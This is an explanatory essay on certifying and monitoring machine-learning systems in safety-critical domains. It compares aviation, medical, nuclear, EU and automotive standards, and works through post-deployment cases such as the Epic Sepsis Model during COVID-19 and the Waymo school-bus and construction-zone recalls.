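Aviation has certified conventional software for decades by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. This is difficult for a trained model because its behaviour comes from data instead of instructions, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. The paper, whose contributors include engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways, separates three sources of error in learning: the type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training examples are only a sample, and the training procedure may stop before it finds the best settings.

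A model with none of these errors would match an ideal target function, which assigns each input an answer from a fixed set of decisions. For the camera car, that set is "car", "pedestrian" and "none", so even this perfect model would have no correct answer for a deer. Delseny and colleagues list specifiability and resilience among their main challenges for certification, and an unseen kind would fall under these two.

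The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent ones for later. Applicants must define an operational design domain for the learned component itself, show that their data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it during flight. They must also plan to record data in service so that they can keep assessing safety. As elsewhere in aviation, the component must be more reliable if its failure would have more severe consequences. The monitoring can check only the features used to define the domain.

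For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed how a device can be updated after approval. A manufacturer that changes an approved device may need new approval, which would make frequent retraining impractical. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for devices with artificial intelligence in December 2024.

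For the chest X-ray classifier, a plan could speed up the response to expected changes, for example by covering retraining on images from a new make of scanner. The FDA would judge the manufacturer's own test criteria for each planned change, so the guidance needs no general threshold. But a plan written in 2018 could not have included a label for COVID-19, and adding one later would probably have gone beyond the plan and required a new application.

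Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has so far mostly published principles and commissioned research rather than set detailed rules. In September 2024 it issued a joint paper on artificial intelligence (AI) with its Canadian and American counterparts. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour. This makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the learned component, and considers monitors and human supervision as ways to handle failures.

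The report also mostly assumes that a model doesn't change after training. A model that kept learning might adapt to new surroundings, but its developers would have to show that every possible change was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Many of the proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to check the model's output before anyone acts on it.

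### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies its main safety duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and consider further risks that emerge from monitoring data. They must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The Act's robustness requirement is that the system be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment, for example through backup systems. After release, providers must monitor performance and report serious incidents.

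None of these duties had taken effect by early October 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as the management of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for artificial intelligence in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

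Road vehicles are largely exempt from the Act. Burton and McDermid, writing when it was still a proposal, explained that it would not apply directly in sectors with their own approval rules, but that lawmakers should take its requirements into account when revising those rules. The Act will therefore affect the makers of the camera car mainly through future vehicle regulations.

### The answers side by side

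| Document and status in October 2026 | Unseen kinds | Evidence | Threshold | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 21448**: 2022 edition current, second edition in draft | Yes, among unknown hazardous scenarios | Analysis, tests and an argument about residual risk | Developers set it | Observe vehicles and resolve problems |
| **ISO/PAS 8800**: published 2024, voluntary | Through requirements on data and the domain | Argument for the learned component | Derived from the vehicle's requirements | Monitor the component |
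| **ISO/TS 5083**: published 2025, voluntary | Through validation of the whole vehicle | Design, verification and validation results | Manufacturer justifies it | Guidance only |
| **UL 4600**: third edition 2023, voluntary | Yes, the safety case has to deal with unknowns | Safety case and independent assessment | None | Track safety performance indicators |
| **UN Regulation**: approved June 2026, not yet in force | Indirectly, through the comparison with a human driver | Safety management, safety case, three types of test | Competent and careful human driver | Monitor and report |
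| **AMLAS and SACE**: published guidance, voluntary | SACE covers operation outside the defined context | Safety argument built up in stages | None | AMLAS covers deployment |
| **Safety Critical Systems Club**: 2022 version, voluntary | Yes, objective ARC1-2 | Evidence for each objective | None | Leaves dealings with regulators to each sector |
| **EASA guidance**: second issue 2024 | Through monitoring of the component's domain | Representative data and test results | Depends on severity of failure | Record data and reassess safety |
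| **FDA guidance**: final since December 2024 | No, covers only planned changes | Change plan with test methods | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | Make changes according to the plan |
| **Adelard for ONR**: March 2026, advice to the regulator | Through monitors and supervision | Analysis of the whole system | None | Assumes the model stays fixed |
| **EU AI Act**: in force, high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Through resilience and monitoring | Risk management and documented tests | Provider defines it | Monitor and report serious incidents |

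The thresholds column has the fewest entries. Where a document has an entry, the manufacturer usually proposes the figure, and an authority or assessor can at most reject it. The comparison with a human driver is the only threshold that comes from outside the manufacturer.

### Foreseeable to whom?

Both the UN rules and the AI Act use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". It usually refers to what a careful team could have expected, whether or not the actual team expected it. Deer are foreseeable in Bavaria, so a team would have a poor excuse for leaving them out even if nobody had thought of them. This gives manufacturers a reason to ask local drivers, because an authority can ask them too. A manufacturer can reasonably be expected to foresee more when situations are described more generally. COVID-19 was not foreseeable in 2018 as a particular disease, but a hospital might have foreseen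 that some new lung disease would appear one day.

Where the standards don't fully cover a system, regulators have to decide how much to demand. Burton and McDermid describe three choices. Regulators can restrict the system until existing standards are enough to assess it, for example by allowing a car to drive itself only in traffic jams. They can accept other evidence of equivalent safety, in which case the manufacturer still bears the burden of proof and monitoring has to make up for the remaining doubt. Or they can prohibit the system. Burton and McDermid know of regulators in other industries who began with prohibition, but see a trend towards more flexible approaches.

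A regulator could choose between these options by requiring manufacturers to assess how hard it is to describe the task completely. Recognising speed-limit signs is comparatively easy to describe, since the authorities publish every sign. Recognising pedestrians in a city is much harder to describe. Burton and McDermid expect that such assessments will only ever compare a new system with ones that engineers already understand well. In 2023 they still regarded the criteria for making these assessments as a subject for research.

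## What has to happen after deployment?

Laws and standards that require monitoring help against unseen kinds of situation only if somebody notices those situations. The camera car's log records a deer only as "none", so finding it takes another source of information, such as a passenger who saw an animal, a radar that detected something solid, or a farmer who lives beside the road.

This is why Burton and McDermid look for the remedy outside the system, and why Gansch and Adee prefer to remove ontological uncertainty during use. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that a safety argument depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings, and that these assumptions may stop being true after release.

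### From a surprise to a revised safety case

Suppose the camera car passes a deer in its lane with half a metre to spare. To record the event, the car must always keep the last minute or so of sensor data, because nobody knows in advance when a deer will appear. It also needs a trigger for saving that data that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a radar echo or a passenger's complaint.

A reviewer then decides whether the deer is a new kind or a known one that the car handled badly. If neither the training data nor the domain description contains deer, it is new. If the developers had written a rule for animals and the car failed to follow it, they have to correct the rule or the model, and a new category would not help. The reviewer also searches older recordings, because the car may have passed earlier deer that nobody noticed.

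The next step is to assess the risk, which is difficult after a single event. If the fleet has driven 5 million km, one deer is consistent with a rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million km to one per 200 million km, at 95 per cent confidence. The operator therefore has to decide whether to restrict the cars before it knows how common the problem is.

The operator can stop the fleet, lower the top speed, or keep the cars off certain roads at certain hours. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo car had already been pulled from high water in San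 Antonio on 4 April. The restriction was an interim measure, and NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final remedy.

Developers extend the model's categories and training data to cover new kinds of situation found after deployment. If they add the label "deer", they also have to relabel older images in which deer are labelled as background, or the model will learn from contradictory examples. They then test the new version on images of deer that they kept out of training, and repeat the old tests because the model may now mislabel pedestrians in brown coats as deer.

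Finally, they revise the safety case. They add deer to the domain description, but they should also ask why their search before release missed them. If they missed deer because nobody drove at dusk, they may have missed other things that appear at dusk too.

### Two proposals for continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means that developers keep collecting evidence and re-examining the safety argument for as long as the system is in use. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Schleiß, Carella and Kurzidem propose a strategy for what they call the "safe ageing" of autonomous systems. They doubt that developers can measure uncertainty soundly, or even list all of it, during design. Their strategy therefore uses monitors to detect when the running system is exposed to a hazardous condition nobody has identified yet. Detection triggers an immediate safety reaction,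 followed by a redesign and an update.

Expecting a system to recognise a danger that its makers don't know about may seem contradictory. Burton and McDermid discuss this problem in designs where a "managing" component supervises a "managed" one. If engineers could state every condition in which the managing component should intervene, they could build the managed component to cope with those conditions itself. The managing component therefore adds protection against unforeseen conditions only if it uses a fundamentally different model. A radar guard that stops the camera car for any solid object would meet this requirement, but people would still have to find out what the object was and decide what to change.

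Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, want systems to assess their risk while running, so that they don't always have to assume the worst case. This makes a system more useful, but the assessment can include only dangers that the system can detect. A car that speeds up because the road looks empty would reach an undetected deer at a higher speed.

Burton and McDermid's own proposal extends monitoring from the system to the company and the regulator:

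| Layer | What to observe | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical and human factors** | The car's surroundings, its internal state and its current risk | The car slows down or stops, or a human supervisor intervenes |
| **Management and operations** | New triggering conditions, changes in how often known events occur, interventions by operators, and whether the safety case still holds | More tests, a design change, a narrower domain or more frequent maintenance |
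| **Regulation and governance** | Differences between predicted and actual risk, causes of accidents and near misses, and the number of updates and changes to safety cases | New rules, revised standards or periodic requalification |

The technical layer is meant to keep the car safe from moment to moment, while the management layer is for finding flaws in the safety argument. Stopping for an unclassified object is the right response at the technical layer, but if the car stops fifty times a week on the same road, the description of that road is probably wrong.

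People at every layer also have to distinguish a real change from a temporary fluctuation. Burton and McDermid leave open how to do this. In 2023, they knew of no public data showing that the car industry was doing such monitoring.

### Indicators that test the safety case

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes UL 4600's safety performance indicators as a way to check continuously that the safety case is still valid. Each indicator needs a threshold beyond which the claim it tests no longer holds.

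The sample claim in the camera car's safety case was that unseen kinds of situation cause no more than one collision per 10 million km. The obvious indicator, the number of such collisions, is a lagging one because it changes only after the harm has happened. It is also slow, since a hundred cars that each drive 250 km a day need 400 days to cover 10 million km.

Leading indicators are meant to change before anyone is hurt. For this claim, the team could count new kinds of situation per kilometre or close passes by unclassified objects. Burton and McDermid warn that people often identify a good leading indicator only by analysing what went wrong.

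An indicator can also measure the wrong thing. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar wanted metrics assigned to requirements instead of components. A novelty detector's alarm count describes a component, and it stays low if the detector misses every deer. How often the car comes within a metre of any solid object relates directly to the requirement not to hit things.

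### When to stop widening the domain

An operator can widen the operational design domain in stages, for example from 100 cars in daylight to 300 cars, then to dusk, then to faster roads. Each stage exposes the cars to new situations while limiting how many people are at risk. The operator should decide in advance which results would stop the expansion.

The camera car's safety case assumes that a new kind appears at most once per 125,000 km, a figure from the Good–Turing estimate. In four weeks, 100 cars drive 700,000 km, so the team should expect at most 5.6 new kinds on average. Suppose it decides to pause expansion if it records 11 or more. If new kinds appear independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these chances of a pause:

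| Actual rate of new kinds | Expected in four weeks | Chance of recording at least 11 |
|---|---|---|
| One per 125,000 km | 5.6 | 3% |
| Twice as high | 11.2 | 56% |
| Three times as high | 16.8 | 95% |

If the rate doubles, the chance of missing the change is 44 per cent after one period but only 8 per cent over three periods. Even if the rate is exactly as claimed, the rule has about a 31 per cent chance of causing at least one unnecessary pause in a year. This may be acceptable, because the cars keep driving in the existing domain during a pause. A new kind of situation that causes an injury, or nearly does, should lead to a restriction at once, whatever the count.

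The team should count new kinds separately for each part of the domain. Suppose a tenth of the driving is now at dusk, where new kinds are three times as common. The expected total of new kinds rises only from 5.6 to 6.7, and the chance of a pause is just 8 per cent. If the team instead pauses after three new kinds at dusk, the chance is 24 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Collecting data at dusk for longer before the next stage would improve detection further.

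Fleet size matters because repairs take time. If a dangerous kind of situation occurs once per million km and developers need 30 days to repair the cars, a fleet of 100 cars that each average 250 km a day without restrictions will meet it again 0.75 times on average before the repair is complete. A fleet of 3,000 will meet it 22.5 times.

### A new disease reaches a deployed model

In early 2020, COVID-19 reached hospitals that were already using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that hundreds of American hospitals used it. Because the model was in use before the disease arrived, it had not been trained on COVID-19 patients.

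Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected its scores from four health systems between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They lined up the hospitals' records by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. These are some of the combined figures:

| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
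|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Between the first and last rows, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but alerts rose by 43 per cent. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The nurses, who were the outside observers here, noticed the effect on their work without having to examine the model.

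Monitoring the share of patients with alerts would have shown the change earlier than monitoring the number of alerts. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share varied between 9 and 10 per cent, and the number between 863 and 983 a day. The share left its usual range in week 1, but the number stayed within its own until week 2 because the hospitals had fewer patients.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show that the model was wrong. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, and many of the alerts may have been correct. Cancelled operations also removed many healthier patients, which can explain why a larger share of patients triggered alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals' procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial infection. The team at Michigan could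 switch off the alerts before answering these questions and find out later whether the model needed retraining.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and Waymo's cars had been built to do so. In autumn 2025, some of the cars stopped or slowed down and then drove past while the lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a function to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software sometimes determined that its own car was blocking the school bus and should move on. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and a repair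 reached all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The account lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but mentions no restriction on driving near schools in the meantime.

Outsiders also collected evidence. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one case in September. The Austin school district documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district counted five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and wanted the cars to stop operating around schools when children were arriving or leaving. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped those operations.

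On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, but for a different reason. The NTSB found that the car had stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No". The car's behaviour looked the same from outside as in the autumn, so a company that only counted how often its cars passed school buses could not have told a software fault from a human error.

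NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The problem was difficult to repair even though school buses were already a familiar category, which suggests that adding a new category to a model is only the first step in handling it safely.

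### Freeway construction zones in 2026

The fullest public record of the cycle from 2026 is Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It also concerns a familiar situation, construction on freeways:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars fail to recognise signs for closed ramps and drive into planned construction zones. |
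| 20 April | A safety committee begins its review and restricts freeway driving until the company has improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, this time until engineers have found and dealt with the causes. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the 3,871 vehicles that can drive on freeways without a driver. |
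| 16 June | It begins to install new software. |
| 25 June | It begins to return to the freeways. |

The April measures did not prevent a related failure in May. In Phoenix the cars had missed signs, while in California they had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June software is broader because it also slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. This rule can work even if the car has never encountered a particular arrangement of cones. The second restriction also had a better end condition, because lifting it required an explanation of the failures as well as a countermeasure.

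### Events that nobody logs

If neither the car nor anybody near it notices a deer, the event never enters the cycle.

Reviewing randomly chosen footage can find events that every automatic trigger missed, but it takes a lot of work. If a new kind of situation appears once per 125,000 km and the cars average 40 km/h, reviewers have to watch an average of 3,125 hours of driving to find one instance.

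Comparing independent records can also help estimate how many cases went unrecorded. Suppose an operator logs 24 cases of its cars passing school buses, cameras on the buses record 20, and 12 cases appear in both. The operator has logged 12 of the cameras' 20 cases, or 60 per cent. If it logged the same share of all cases, the total is about 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. The two records contain 32 different cases, so both have missed about eight. This estimate is too low if the same circumstances hide a case from both, as fog might. The method also requires somebody outside the company to keep a record. A school district has a reason to watch for cars passing its buses, but nobody has a similar reason to watch for deer.

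### What an update does to earlier evidence

Every repair changes the tested system. NHTSA notes that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the school-bus fault came with the August software, so it could not have appeared during those miles.

Frequent updates leave little time to gather new evidence. NHTSA estimates that Waymo's fleet drives about two million miles a week. If Waymo released new software every four weeks, each version would drive about eight million miles. If no failures of a given type occurred in that distance, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their rate would be about one per 2.7 million miles. No version would drive far enough to show by itself that deaths are rare.

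Developers can reply that most of a system stays the same from one version to the next. They can replay old recordings through the new software, run it silently alongside the old version, and install it on a few cars first. Troubitsyna and colleagues also want tools that show which parts of a safety case a change affects, though they note that safety cases lack the standard structure such tools would need. These measures justify keeping some of the earlier evidence, but they are less convincing when a change to one function alters another, as the new predictions altered Waymo's rule for priority vehicles.

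### Who bears the risk while the system learns?

When developers find a robotaxi's faults on public roads, part of the risk falls on people who, unlike its passengers, didn't choose to be involved, such as a child getting off a school bus. The company gains most of the knowledge that comes from running the fleet.

Defenders of deployment reply that waiting also leads to deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. NPR reports that Waymo claims 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries in the cities where it operates, and that two independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. Human drivers also break the school-bus rule. In the Austin case of 12 January, only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus belonged to Waymo.

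This is a good argument for allowing the cars on the road, but a weaker one for letting a known fault continue. Burton and McDermid doubt that it is ethically acceptable to compare human errors directly with systematic errors by machines. A driver who passes a bus makes one mistake, but a software fault can repeat it in thousands of cars until somebody repairs or restricts them. Keeping the cars away from schools for two hours a day would have protected the children most exposed to the fault while engineers worked on it, and given up little of the safety benefit that Waymo claims.
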